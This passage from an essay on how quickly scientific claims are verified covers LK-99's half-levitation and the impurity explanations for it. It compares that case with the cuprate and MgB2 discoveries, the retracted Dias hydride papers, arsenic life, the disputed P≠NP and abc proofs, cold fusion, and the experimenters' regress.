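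A magnetic field magnetises a long or flat piece of ferromagnetic material most easily along its length, so it turns the piece to line up with the field, like a compass needle. The field points almost straight up over the middle of a magnet, so a light flake there rises onto its edge. The magnet still attracts the flake, so one end never leaves the surface. A larger piece from the same synthesis was just as ferromagnetic but did not tilt, presumably because of its weight and shape.

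The Korean video fits this account. Habamahoro and colleagues noted that the heavy end of the sample stayed on the magnet and that the flat part followed the spreading field lines when someone pushed it. Superconductors in classroom demonstrations, by contrast, trap some of the magnetic field, so they can hover without touching the magnet and resist being moved.

*Investigation into the nature behind the interesting half levitation behavior* (2023) found that a diamagnetic material could half-levitate too, and that uneven composition could change how a piece tilted. Viewers therefore could not tell from the video even which kind of ordinary magnetism was involved. *Ferromagnetic and insulating behavior in both half magnetic levitation and non-levitation LK-99* (2023) reports that pieces were ferromagnetic and insulating whether or not they half-levitated.

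The source of the ferromagnetism was less certain. Guo and colleagues left the question open, while other groups suggested iron contamination, oxidation during the synthesis or clusters of copper atoms. Specialists could discount the video without settling this, because measurements had shown that the flakes were magnetic and had electrical resistance.

### The Stuttgart crystals

Impurities could explain the Korean data, but LK-99 itself might still have been a superconductor that nobody had tested properly. Puphal, Akbar and colleagues (2023), in *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O*, addressed this by growing pure single crystals. They made them from only oxides and phosphates, so copper sulphide could not form. Lamps melted a narrow zone between two rods of the material, and a crystal grew as the zone moved at about a millimetre an hour.

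The crystals were transparent, with a purple-brown tint. Transparent materials are usually insulators, but a few superconductors also let light through, so the group tried to measure the resistance as well. It was above several million ohms. The magnetic susceptibility was about −0.00015, close to that of the metal bismuth and nearly 7,000 times weaker than a superconductor's. The group saw no sign of a superconducting transition between 2 and 800 K.

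Misplaced copper is unlikely to explain why the magnetic measurements showed no superconductivity. The X-ray analysis found copper at both kinds of lead site, including the one that produced flat bands in Griffin's calculation, although the uncertainties were large. The amount of copper also varied widely between regions, so if the right amount in the right place made LK-99 superconduct, the measurements should have detected it in at least some of them.

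### When specialists stopped doubting

By 15 August more than 15 laboratories had reported no superconductivity, but most had followed the same incomplete recipe, so their failures were not fully independent. Two other results were stronger evidence against the claim. The copper sulphide measurements reproduced the main electrical signs of superconductivity without a superconductor, and the results from the Stuttgart crystals did not depend on the recipe.

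Michael Fuhrer, a physicist at Monash University in Australia, told Harris that the result from Zhu and colleagues, posted 17 days after the Korean preprints, was "the final nail in the coffin". Richard Greene, a superconductivity researcher at the University of Maryland, told Scientific American that it was slightly too early for a final verdict, though he thought one was close. Nature reported on 16 August that LK-99 was not a superconductor. The decisive tests came between 8 and 11 August, and most specialists had accepted the conclusion by mid-August, less than four weeks after the announcement.

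Colman kept what he called a spark of hope that some unknown impurity in the Korean samples might superconduct. Outside laboratories could not rule this out. If only one grain in a batch of several grams had the property, he said, nobody could expect to reproduce it. But the preprints had made a different claim, about a named compound with a specified structure. Fuhrer also thought it unlikely that anyone would prove the original samples contained no superconductor. He argued that since there was a simple alternative explanation, there was no reason to believe the extraordinary one, and he described the Korean team as competent scientists who had been fooled by a subtle effect.

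### The Korean committee and the team's replies

The Korean Society of Superconductivity and Cryogenics set up a verification committee on 2 August. Kim Chang-Young of Seoul National University led the committee, whose members came from Seoul National, Sungkyunkwan University and Pohang University of Science and Technology. The committee said at the outset that neither the preprints nor the videos supported the claim. The next day it asked the original team for a good sample.

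The team replied that it would provide a sample only after the journal APL Materials had finished reviewing its paper, which could take weeks or months. Lee had submitted the paper on 23 July. TechCrunch acknowledged that a team with little material might want to keep it for the referees, but noted that LK-99 was relatively simple to make, so more should have been easy to produce. Without the team's samples, nobody else could test its best argument, which was that those samples contained something everyone else's lacked.

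The committee's final report, published in December 2023, concluded that neither the original data nor the replication attempts in Korea and abroad gave any reason to regard LK-99 as a room-temperature superconductor. The team that made the claim had still not given the committee a sample.

The authors spent part of the first week arguing over the preprints. Young-Wan Kwon, a former chief technology officer of the start-up, had posted the three-author preprint. Lee said Kwon had done so without permission and the work was incomplete. Hyun-Tak Kim, a physicist at the College of William & Mary in Virginia and an author of the other preprint, told New Scientist that Kwon's version contained "many defects". Kwon nevertheless presented the findings at a symposium at Korea University on 28 July.

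Hyun-Tak Kim continued to defend the result. He gave the New York Times a new levitation video, and on 4 August he told the Korean broadcaster SBS that good samples were over 5,000 times as diamagnetic as graphite, which he thought only superconductivity could explain. He was repeating an earlier figure, which is higher than a superconductor could produce. When Harris asked about the copper sulphide, Lee did not respond, and Kim said he would answer criticisms through the journal's review. APL Materials later published the Stuttgart paper.

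### Later claims, 2023 to 2026

Some groups kept working on modified versions of LK-99. Researchers at several Chinese universities reported that, below 250 K (−23 °C), their material absorbed microwaves in a way that resembled superconductivity. The signal disappeared when they rotated the sample in a magnetic field and took about two days to return. A team from China and Japan then reported a possible Meissner effect near room temperature. Its samples were diamagnetic in a weak field of 25 oersted, less than a typical fridge magnet produces, but became paramagnetic, or weakly attracted to the field, at 200 oersted. A later study found that a version with added sulphur had a resistance roughly like copper's, which is low but not zero.

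In March 2024 Hyun-Tak Kim presented the Korean material at a meeting of the American Physical Society under a new name, PCPOSOS, which reflects the addition of sulphur to its formula. Other laboratories did not confirm superconductivity afterwards, and specialists remained unconvinced.

The newer claims relied heavily on magnetic measurements. The team from China and Japan had cooled its sample once with a magnetic field on and once without, and the two magnetisation curves separated. This happens in many superconductors, because they trap magnetic field. It also happens in a magnetic glass, where small clusters of magnetic atoms freeze in disordered directions as the temperature falls. The material's state depends on how it cooled and can change slowly for hours. The team had itself reported a glass-like memory effect.

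*Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026) attributes the materials' low-temperature magnetic anomalies to the glassy freezing of interacting magnetic clusters. All the samples contained a significant amount of covellite (CuS), a different copper sulphide from the Cu₂S that explained the resistance drop. The researchers repeated the strategy that had worked in August 2023 and tested the impurity alone. They measured a pellet of commercial covellite and identified covellite as the main cause of the separated curves.

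Covellite may not be the only cause of the separated curves. The Stuttgart crystals contained no sulphur, yet their curves also separated, and their magnetisation drifted over time at a fixed temperature of 2 K. Puphal and colleagues attributed this behaviour to clusters of copper atoms in the apatite, though they could not exclude traces of iron. These crystals were electrical insulators, so separated curves in an LK-99 sample are very weak evidence of superconductivity.

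## True claims confirmed quickly and false claims that lasted for years

Cold fusion, OPERA's neutrinos and LK-99 are not enough to show what makes verification fast. All three claims were false, and most specialists had made up their minds about each within a year. A reader who knew only these cases might conclude that researchers reject errors quickly but accept discoveries slowly, or that any claim is settled quickly if it is famous enough. These cases can't test either idea because they include no true claim and no error that lasted. People retell them partly because each claim failed quickly and publicly, which biases the sample.

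Seven other claims help to fill the gap. The times below run from the first publication or announcement.

| Claim | Made public | Main check by outsiders | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper oxides superconduct at up to 35 K (true) | September 1986 | Replication in Tokyo and Houston | About two months |
| Magnesium diboride superconducts at 39 K (true) | January 2001 | Replication in the US and Britain | Three weeks |
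| A hydride superconducts at 15 °C under extreme pressure (retracted) | October 2020 | Analysis of the published data | 23 months to retraction |
| A lutetium hydride superconducts at 21 °C (retracted) | March 2023 | Replication attempts | About a week to the first null result |
| A bacterium builds its DNA with arsenic (retracted) | December 2010 | Tests of the bacterium and its DNA | 19 months to publication |
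| P is not equal to NP (proof failed) | August 2010 | Online reading of the proof | About a week |
| The abc conjecture is true (proof disputed) | August 2012 | Reading by specialists | Six years to the main published objection |

These seven cases are not a random sample either, so they don't show what share of surprising claims turn out to be true, but they can still rule out simple explanations, such as that only false claims are resolved quickly.

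### Copper-oxide superconductors, 1986 to 1987

Between 1973 and 1986, the highest confirmed temperature for superconductivity was 23.3 K (−250 °C). The best materials were metallic compounds of niobium, and most specialists expected little from oxides, which usually do not conduct electricity. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, of IBM's research laboratory near Zurich, searched among oxides anyway. In January 1986, Bednorz cooled an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper and saw its resistivity suddenly fall by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, the pair got the drop to start at 35 K by changing the composition and heat treatment.

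Bednorz and Müller's first paper, "Possible High Tc Superconductivity in the Ba-La-Cu-O System", offered much the same kind of evidence as the LK-99 preprints. Bednorz and Müller (1987) recall in *Perovskite-type oxides* that the samples contained at least two compounds and that they could not yet tell which one superconducted. They had no magnetic measurements. They knew that many earlier reports of high-temperature superconductivity could not be reproduced, so they looked for an ordinary explanation for the drop in resistance, such as a change from one metallic state to another. They thought this unlikely because a larger current moved the drop to a lower temperature. The LK-99 measurements later showed that such evidence can mislead, since a current also heats the sample.

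The two cases diverged when IBM's new magnetometer was ready in September 1986. Bednorz and a visiting colleague, Masaaki Takashige, first practised on lead, a known superconductor, to check that the instrument did not give false results. They then measured an oxide sample whose resistance had shown no sudden drop, and it did not expel a magnetic field. The samples that did show a drop became diamagnetic at temperatures slightly below it. A fault in one instrument could hardly have made the electrical and magnetic measurements agree sample by sample.

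The paper had little effect at first. *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors* (Chu, Deng and Lv, 2015) attributes this to earlier false alarms, the paper's lack of magnetic data, its modest title and the small number of people still looking for better superconductors. But groups in Tokyo, Houston and Beijing that had kept working on oxides saw its importance at once.

Paul Chu, who led the Houston group, read the paper on 8 November. In *The Search for Higher Tc in Houston* (Chu, 2017), he recalls that his group had reproduced the result by Thanksgiving, 27 November. Bednorz and Müller learned from a Japanese newspaper dated 28 November that Shoji Tanaka's group at the University of Tokyo had also reproduced it. On 4 December, Chu announced his result at a meeting in Boston, and Koichi Kitazawa then revealed that the Tokyo group had seen electrical and magnetic signs of superconductivity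 and had identified the compound responsible. Most of the two months between publication and confirmation had passed before researchers who could reproduce the result read the paper, and the laboratory work in Houston then took less than three weeks.

The work spread quickly after Boston. *Personal history of my engagement with cuprate superconductivity, 1986-2010* (2010) describes a talk that Kitazawa gave at Bell Labs on the same trip. The ceramicist Bob Cava left early to start his furnaces, and before the end of the year he had raised the critical temperature nearly ten degrees by using strontium instead of barium.

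The next discovery shows that a real effect can be hard to reproduce. From late November, Chu's group occasionally saw resistance drops at around 70 K in its mixed samples. On 12 January 1987, one sample showed a strong magnetic signal at temperatures up to about 96 K. The sample degraded, the signal was gone the next day, and the group failed to reproduce it in two weeks of further attempts. An outsider who knew only about those two weeks would have had good reason to dismiss the claim.

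Chu had already named a promising mixture of yttrium, barium and copper oxide in a patent application, but his laboratory tried and failed to make it. His former student Maw-Kuen Wu and Wu's students made the same nominal mixture in Huntsville, Alabama, before the end of January, and found stable superconductivity above 90 K. In the odds calculation, *s* was well below 1 even for the group that had thought of the material.

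Outside groups could not follow Chu's recipe until he disclosed the composition, about two weeks after he reported the result, according to Physics Today. Dozens of groups then repeated the experiment, and researchers isolated the superconducting compound in only a few days. It superconducts above 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper and easier to handle than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors required, so a laboratory could now easily demonstrate the Meissner effect. Physics Today found just one abstract on the original barium–lanthanum oxide among the 3,080 contributed abstracts in the programme of the American Physical Society's March meeting, so the organisers added a special session.

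### Magnesium diboride, 2001

On 10 January 2001, Jun Akimitsu of Aoyama-Gakuin University told a symposium in Sendai, Japan, that magnesium diboride superconducts at 39 K. This temperature was far below the record for copper oxides but almost twice the record for a simple metallic compound. Many in the audience went straight home to check the result, according to Physics World (2001). Physics World's *Metal superconductors reach new high* (2001) reported that groups at Ames Laboratory in Iowa, Birmingham and Cambridge had reproduced it by 2 February.

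The Ames group posted its preprint on 31 January, 21 days after the talk and a month before Akimitsu's own paper came out in Nature. In *Boron Isotope Effect in Superconducting MgB2*, Bud'ko, Lapertot and colleagues describe a synthesis that any equipped laboratory could follow. They sealed magnesium and boron in a tantalum tube, sealed that inside a quartz tube, and heated it at 950 °C for two hours. A laboratory could even skip the synthesis, because the Ames group found that commercial powder of 98% purity superconducted at 37.5 K. Physics Today's *New Conventional Superconductor Found with a Surprisingly High Tc* (2001) gives the powder's price as less than two dollars a gram.

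The signal was also very hard to produce by mistake. After correction for the shape of the grains, measurements showed that the Ames samples expelled essentially all of the magnetic field. The group then made one sample with boron-10, which superconducted below 40.2 K, and another with the heavier boron-11, which superconducted below 39.2 K. The same one-degree shift appeared in measurements of magnetisation and heat capacity. In conventional superconductors, vibrations of the atoms bind the electrons into pairs. Lighter atoms vibrate faster, so theory predicted that the boron-10 sample would superconduct at a higher temperature. A contaminated batch or a bad contact would be unlikely to produce this shift.

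With *s* near 1 and *f* near zero, one careful replication was almost enough, and researchers immediately began asking how the material worked. More than 40 preprints had appeared by the time Physics Today went to press. Magnesium diboride is evidence against the idea that specialists are slow to accept surprising good news. But its superconductivity contradicted no established law and was easier to believe than cold fusion or faster-than-light neutrinos. Theorists had placed the limit for conventional superconductors near its transition temperature, but not firmly below it.

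Chemists had known magnesium diboride for about half a century before anyone reported that it was a superconductor. Bud'ko and Canfield (2015), in *Superconductivity of magnesium diboride*, point out that earlier researchers had measured its heat capacity from 18 K to room temperature, a range that includes the superconducting transition, without reporting an anomaly. Two physicists who discovered several superconducting borides in the 1950s also missed it. Zack Fisk of Florida State University suggested that one of them had used an arc furnace, in which the magnesium would have boiled away before the boron melted. Decades without a reported effect are very weak evidence against it if nobody has done the right test.

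### Two hydrides from one laboratory, 2020 to 2023

In October 2020 Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and his colleagues reported in Nature that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen superconducted at about 15 °C and 267 gigapascals (GPa), or 2.6 million atmospheres, a pressure close to that in the Earth's outer core. Researchers reach such pressures by squeezing a speck of material between the tips of two diamonds, which often break. Few laboratories could attempt this, and the paper did not establish the compound's exact composition or crystal structure, so a group that failed to reproduce the result could not be sure it had made the same compound.

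High pressure slows the confirmation of good results too. In 2015 a group in Germany led by Mikhail Eremets reported superconductivity in a sulphur hydride at 203 K and around 200 GPa, and most specialists now accept it. But Chu wrote in 2017 that, as far as he knew, only one other laboratory had reproduced the drop in resistance, and it had collaborated with Eremets. So when Dias's paper appeared, a shortage of independent results was not a sign that anything was wrong.

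Critics examined the data instead. The metal parts of a pressure cell produce a much larger magnetic signal than the tiny sample does, so researchers have to subtract a background to see the Meissner effect. Jorge Hirsch, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, asked for the raw measurements, but Dias's group did not release them until more than a year after publication. Hirsch and Dirk van der Marel of the University of Geneva then argued that one of the published curves was the sum of a smooth curve and a set of equal steps, which a real measurement would not produce. Nature retracted the paper in September 2022, over the objections of all its authors, because the group had subtracted the background using a non-standard method that the paper did not describe.

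In March 2023 the same laboratory claimed in Nature that lutetium hydride containing a little nitrogen superconducted at 21 °C and about 1 GPa (10,000 atmospheres), a pressure many laboratories can reach. About a week later, a group in Nanjing posted *Absence of near-ambient superconductivity in LuH2±xNy* (2023). Its sample had the dark-blue colour and crystal structure expected from the Rochester paper, but did not superconduct at any temperature down to 10 K, at pressures up to 6 GPa. The group saw a kink in the resistivity and magnetisation near 300 K at normal pressure, which it thought might come from hydrogen or nitrogen atoms rearranging.

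Other null results followed, though some were weaker than their titles suggest. *No evidence of superconductivity in the compressed sample* (2023) describes a sample made from lutetium foil in a mixture of hydrogen and nitrogen gas. The group found no nitrogen in the product, so it had tested a different material from the one claimed to superconduct. *Observation of non-superconducting phase changes in LuH2±xNy* (2023) notes that samples from different laboratories shared a crystal structure but differed in colour and nitrogen content, so Dias's supporters could still blame the failures on the wrong amount of nitrogen. *Anatomy of the band structure of the newest apparent near-ambient superconductor* (2023) reports that by June researchers had tested versions with and without nitrogen, one of them at up to about 7 GPa and down to 1.5 K, without finding the claimed effect.

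The lutetium samples also changed colour under pressure, and the Rochester group had linked a pink colour to superconductivity. The colour change was real. *Pressure induced color change and evolution of metallic behavior* (2023) reports that a sample turned from dark blue to pink-violet and back again as the pressure rose and fell. But other groups saw similar changes in lutetium hydride that did not superconduct, so seeing the same colour did not show that a laboratory had reproduced the superconductivity.

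A group at the University of Illinois Chicago did report a favourable result that summer, after measuring the resistance of a sample from Dias's laboratory. The group had tested the original material, which nobody outside Korea was able to do with LK-99. The result could still be interpreted another way. *The near room-temperature upsurge of electrical resistivity in Lu-H-N is not superconductivity* (2023) proposes that the resistance changed because the material switched between a metal and a poor conductor. Copper sulphide had produced a similar false sign of superconductivity in LK-99.

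Nature retracted the lutetium paper in November 2023, eight months after publishing it, at the request of eight of its eleven authors. They said the paper did not accurately describe where the materials came from or how the group made the measurements and processed the data. In 2024 Nature's news team reported that an investigation for the University of Rochester had concluded that Dias committed research misconduct, which he had denied.

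The two hydrides are a useful comparison because the laboratory, the journal and the kind of claim stayed the same while the required pressure fell by a factor of more than 200. Other groups reported null results within weeks for the lower-pressure hydride, which was easier to test, while the higher-pressure claim ended in an argument over data. Pressure was not the only difference, because by 2023 the first retraction had made other groups wary, and some were ready to start the same day.

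### Arsenic-based life, 2010 to 2025

All known organisms use phosphorus in the backbone of their DNA. On 2 December 2010, Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported in Science that GFAJ-1, a bacterium from Mono Lake in California, could use arsenic instead. They had grown it in a medium with plenty of arsenic and no added phosphorus.

Biologists found two serious problems within days. Astronomy's *Science retracts controversial ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) lists them as the instability of an arsenic backbone and possible phosphate contamination of the experiments. The paper's own figures also weakened its claim. According to *Widely panned arsenic life paper gets retracted* (2025), a biochemist told Nature at the time that the DNA held 26 times more phosphorus than arsenic. Even if all the arsenic had been in the backbone, phosphorus would have filled about 96% of the places. Water breaks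 arsenic links quickly, so a strand with arsenic in one of every 27 places should have fallen into short pieces.

Testing the claim by experiment took longer. Rosemary Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia, obtained the bacterium, wrote on a public blog about her attempts to grow it, and sent purified DNA to collaborators at Princeton. They found no arsenic bound into the DNA, which also stayed intact in water. Her group posted a preprint in early 2012, and Science published it that July alongside a Swiss study, which found that GFAJ-1 tolerates arsenic very well but still needs phosphorus to grow.

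Few other groups tried to repeat the arsenic experiment. The work needed a live culture, chemicals almost free of phosphate and months of careful purification, and many critics thought the claim too weak to deserve the effort. LK-99 drew dozens of attempts partly because success would have made a laboratory famous, while a group repeating the arsenic experiment could expect, at best, to confirm what most colleagues already thought.

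Science did not retract the paper until 24 July 2025, according to Science Chronicle's *At long last, Science retracts controversial, hyped up paper on ‘arsenic life’* (2025). The editors explained that in 2012 the journal had reserved retractions mainly for misconduct, and they did not accuse the team of misconduct. Under their newer rule, quoted in *Authors of controversial 2010 arsenic based life study clap back*, a journal may retract a paper if its experiments "do not support its key conclusions". The researchers rejected the decision and stood by their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025).

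The chemist Steven Benner, who had spoken as the outside sceptic at NASA's 2010 press conference, also opposed the retraction. He told Dan Vergano, in *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*, that journals should leave honest mistakes in place as a lesson in how science corrects them. His argument is reasonable for specialists, who had known since 2012 that the claim was wrong, but less so for a student who finds the paper in a database and does not know about the replies.

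Most biologists doubted the claim within a week of its announcement, so the retraction date is a poor measure of how long they believed it.

### Two proofs that people checked

Mathematicians can check a proof without a furnace or a rare bacterium, so one might expect proofs to get quick answers. Some do.

On 6 August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, sent several experts a manuscript of about a hundred pages in which he claimed to prove that P is not equal to NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that fast. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. The manuscript was on the web within two days, and readers went through it together on computer scientist Richard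 Lipton's blog and on a shared wiki.

Deolalikar considered *k*-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. For certain random lists, the solutions fall into many widely separated clusters, and he argued that no fast algorithm could handle such a complicated set of solutions. Readers pointed to a similar problem, XORSAT, whose solutions can form the same kind of clusters. XORSAT is easy because its conditions are linear equations, which a computer can solve by ordinary elimination. An argument that relied only on the clusters would therefore wrongly imply that XORSAT is hard. This comparison let readers test the whole strategy without finding the faulty line.

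Neil Immerman, an expert in the branch of logic Deolalikar had used, also found an error in the argument itself. Deolalikar had translated fast algorithms into logical formulas, but his later steps applied only to a restricted kind of formula. At most he had shown that a weaker class of algorithms could not solve *k*-SAT. Lipton published Immerman's letter on 12 August, and within about a week of the manuscript's release most specialists had stopped expecting anyone to repair the proof. Deolalikar said he would fix the problems but did not produce a proof that other experts accepted.

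Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers on 30 August 2012, about 500 pages in all, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. The product of the different prime numbers that divide *a*, *b* or *c* is called *r*. Usually *c* is smaller than *r*, but there are exceptions, such as 1 + 8 = 9, where *r* is 2 × 3 = 6. The conjecture states that for any fixed power above 1, however close to 1, *c* is larger than *r* raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

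In October 2012 two mathematicians found an error in the later papers, and Mochizuki revised them. The central argument was much harder to assess because it relied on a theory he had built on years of his earlier work, with its own vocabulary. Readers had to learn all of this before they could judge the last step. Deolalikar had combined ideas that different readers already knew, so a logician could check the logic while others checked the statistics. Mochizuki declined to lecture on his theory abroad, and workshops in Oxford in 2015 and Kyoto in 2016 did not produce a shared understanding of it.

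The German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with Mochizuki in March 2018. Later that year they published a report identifying a gap in the third paper's proof of Corollary 3.12, on which the result depends. Mochizuki compares quantities from different copies of the same mathematical object. Scholze and Stix argued that matching the copies consistently makes the crucial inequality useless. Mochizuki replied that their simplifications removed essential distinctions and left a theory that was no longer his. A journal published by his own institute printed the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Most number theorists outside his circle still do not treat the conjecture as proved.

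This dispute resembles the experimenters' regress. Mochizuki's supporters judge whether a reader has understood the theory partly by whether the reader accepts the proof, so they can dismiss an expert's objection as a misunderstanding. Pons and Fleischmann's defenders similarly dismissed null results as bad electrochemistry. A computer-checked proof would make it much harder to dismiss objections to the theory this way.

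A correct proof can take years to check. Grigori Perelman posted the first part of his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, in November 2002. Several teams spent more than three years writing out the details before specialists generally agreed, in 2006, that it was correct. Perelman's papers were terse, but he answered questions on a lecture tour of the United States in 2003, and the experts who worked through his argument could explain it to people who had never met him.

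## What made fast verification possible

Eight of the claims described so far were experimental. For each, the table gives the number of days from the announcement to four later events, with ranges or approximate figures where only the month is on record. A formal verdict means an official panel's report, a joint announcement by the experimenters or a journal's retraction.

| Claim and announcement | First independent result | Decisive test | Cause of error made public | Formal verdict |
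|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold fusion, 23 March 1989 | Within 26 | 39 | Never established for the heat | 230 |
| OPERA, 23 September 2011 | 175 | 175 | 153 | 259 |
| LK-99, 22 July 2023 | 9 | 17 to 20 | 17 | 132 to 162 |
| Copper oxides, September 1986 | 58 to 87 | 65 to 94 | True claim | None needed |
| Magnesium diboride, 10 January 2001 | 21 | 21 | True claim | None needed |
| Extreme-pressure hydride, October 2020 | Over 365 (data analysis) | Over 365 | About 700 | About 700 |
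| Lutetium hydride, March 2023 | About 7 | No single test | Disputed | About 240 |
| Arsenic-based life, 2 December 2010 | About 420 | About 580 | Suspected within days | 5,348 |

Some of these dates are judgements. The OPERA row counts only measurements of flight time, and many physicists never believed the result. For cold fusion, day 39 is the Baltimore meeting, which persuaded physicists more than chemists. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, point out that serious interest continued for months. At a workshop in October 1989, the co-chairs said that artefacts and equipment errors could not explain the effects. One of them was Paul Chu, who had led the Houston work on copper oxides.

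With LK-99, everything except the formal verdict happened within three weeks. The decisive test of cold fusion came in under six weeks, but nobody ever established exactly how the Utah heat readings went wrong, and defenders of the claim have cited that gap ever since. OPERA's own team announced a possible cause before any other team had published a flight time. With the copper oxides, finding readers for the paper took longer than the laboratory work. Biologists objected to the arsenic claim within days, but more than a year passed before anyone reported a test of the bacterium's DNA. In all six false or retracted claims, the formal verdict came last or at the same time as the explanation, so its date is a poor guide to when specialists made up their minds.

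### Five conditions

One condition for fast verification was that labs could attempt a replication cheaply, with common equipment. LK-99 met this condition, and cold fusion also looked cheap to test. McAllister (1992), in *Competition Among Scientific Disciplines in Cold Nuclear Fusion Research*, puts the cost of the apparatus at a few thousand dollars, when the United States was spending just over $500 million a year on conventional fusion.

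OPERA's claim was checked quickly even though almost nobody could repeat the measurement. Cohen and Glashow needed only the published speed and energies to argue that neutrinos travelling that fast would have lost energy along the way, and the ICARUS team tested this with neutrinos it had already recorded. An easy indirect test can therefore make fast verification possible when replication is difficult.

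**A complete public recipe or complete data** made fast verification possible. Magnesium diboride is the best example, because a laboratory could buy the compound and cool it. Goodstein says that once the recipe for the copper oxides was known, any competent scientist could make a sample that worked, so nobody complained about missing control experiments. He thought a dependable recipe for excess heat would probably have won Pons and Fleischmann a Nobel Prize.

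Specialists reached a conclusion about LK-99 in less than four weeks, even though its recipe left out important details. They could do this because the recipe was complete enough for chemists to predict the impurity it would produce, which they could then test alone. Missing steps in a recipe weaken null results more than they delay them.

Fast verification may have been possible because the claims had several consequences that outsiders could check without repeating the work. This explanation fits OPERA. It also fits cold fusion, where a physicist could compare the claimed heat with the missing neutrons on the evening of the press conference. It does not fit the arsenic claim, because critics made such checks at once but the experimental test still took over a year.

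An indirect test also works only if the claimant is committed to the consequence being tested. Labinger and Weininger (2005) observe in *Controversy in Chemistry* that cold fusion researchers were not committed to any theory, so evidence against neutron emission did not oblige them to give up their claim of excess heat. The Korean team, by contrast, had committed itself to zero resistance and the Meissner effect by calling LK-99 a superconductor.

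Fast verification was possible partly because many able people were free to drop other work, as they were for cold fusion. About 7,000 people, most of them enthusiastic chemists, attended a special session of the American Chemical Society in April 1989, according to Labinger and Weininger. McAllister attributes part of the energy to rivalry between chemists and physicists. Chemists seemed to have reached a goal that physicists had pursued for decades, while fusion physicists had seen their American funding fall by nearly half since the late 1970s and had reason to defend their field.

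The copper-oxide superconductors were confirmed quickly even though few people were still looking for better superconductors in 1986. Groups in Tokyo and Houston were enough to confirm the discovery, because they already had the furnaces, the instruments and an interest in oxides. Having many laboratories involved helps most when nobody knows in advance which one has the relevant skill. With LK-99, for example, people who had worked on copper sulphide had the useful knowledge.

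Preprints let laboratories share results faster than journals could, and those testing LK-99 and magnesium diboride posted theirs within days or weeks. Critics of the extreme-pressure hydride could have posted an analysis overnight in 2020, but verification was slow because Dias's group withheld the raw measurements for more than a year, leaving little to analyse.

Eight hand-picked cases are not enough to rank the five conditions, especially as several tend to occur together. The cases do suggest that fast verification requires at least one affordable test whose result most specialists will accept, and a few groups ready to run it. LK-99, magnesium diboride and OPERA had both from the start. The extreme-pressure hydride claim did not have both until its data came out, and the arsenic claim had the test but few groups volunteered to run it.

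### The experimenters' regress and calibration

Specialists cannot accept a test's result unless they agree that the test was done competently. Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, summarizes Collins's regress as a circle in which outcomes are judged correct because good apparatus produced them, while apparatus is judged good because it produces correct outcomes. This is harmless when everyone knows what the outcome should be, but when the outcome is in dispute, each side can dismiss the other's experiment as bad.

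Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, based the argument on the search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with large metal bars, but six other experiments found nothing. Collins argued that because these experiments were not exact copies of Weber's, physicists could not reject his result on experimental grounds alone. In his view, they settled the dispute by negotiation, in which careers and existing commitments played a part.

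Franklin replied that physicists had good experimental reasons for rejecting Weber's claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which sets out his case, the critics calibrated their detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy, and detected them. Weber's detector, analysed by his preferred method, missed such pulses. The critics also tried his method on their own data and still saw no gravitational waves. Weber had also reported matching signals from two detectors when the recordings were in fact four hours apart, and had admitted a programming error that created false matches.

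Collins answered that a pulse from a laboratory device is only a stand-in for a gravitational wave, and Weber could have held out longer by denying that the two affect a detector in the same way. But he would then have had to defend the awkward claim that his bars responded to gravitational waves and missed ordinary pulses of similar energy. Calibration cannot force a determined claimant to give up, but it can make the remaining excuses much less plausible.

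Franklin's reply to Collins's objection about stand-ins works very well for the instruments used in the cold fusion dispute. A calorimeter responds to a watt from a small electric heater just as it would to a watt from fusion, and a laboratory can test a neutron detector with a source that emits neutrons at a known rate. A null result from well-calibrated instruments therefore means that the cell produced no detectable heat or neutrons.

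But calibrating the instruments cannot establish that the palladium was in the right condition. In 1989 the only accepted sign of a good palladium rod was that it produced heat, so the regress reappeared in the choice of metal. Defenders later proposed a loading threshold, which in principle let a sceptic break the circle by measuring the loading first and then looking for heat. Goodstein reports that at a conference in Hawaii in December 1993, American and Japanese groups said they never saw excess heat below the threshold and nearly always saw it above. He found the Japanese experiment impressive on paper and wanted capable rivals to try to prove it wrong. By the Energy Department's second review in 2004, however, proponents had still not used the threshold to produce a demonstration that convinced most outsiders.

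New Energy Times' *The Rebirth of Cold Fusion*, a book sympathetic to the field, includes an accusation that the Caltech group adjusted its calibration constant whenever excess heat appeared. Doing this without an independent check would have guaranteed a null result on heat. But the same account also describes readings of negative excess heat, which suggest an unstable calibration more than a hidden source of energy. The dispute affects only Caltech's heat measurements, not its neutron counts.

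The philosopher William McKinney thought the false gamma-ray peak was the decisive evidence against cold fusion, because analysis of the published evidence had exposed it without appealing to social agreement. Labinger and Weininger doubt that refuting one signal is enough to dismiss all the others. McKinney's argument is sound for the claim that Fleischmann and Pons had detected neutrons from fusion, but it does not explain the heat they reported.

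### How fax, e-mail and the press carried the claims

Bruce Lewenstein, who studies science communication at Cornell University, began collecting material on cold fusion during the dispute. He wanted to record what people believed each month, before they could rewrite their memories. His archive holds 50 to 60 interviews, 1,000 to 2,000 press articles and at least 50 megabytes of messages from the early internet.

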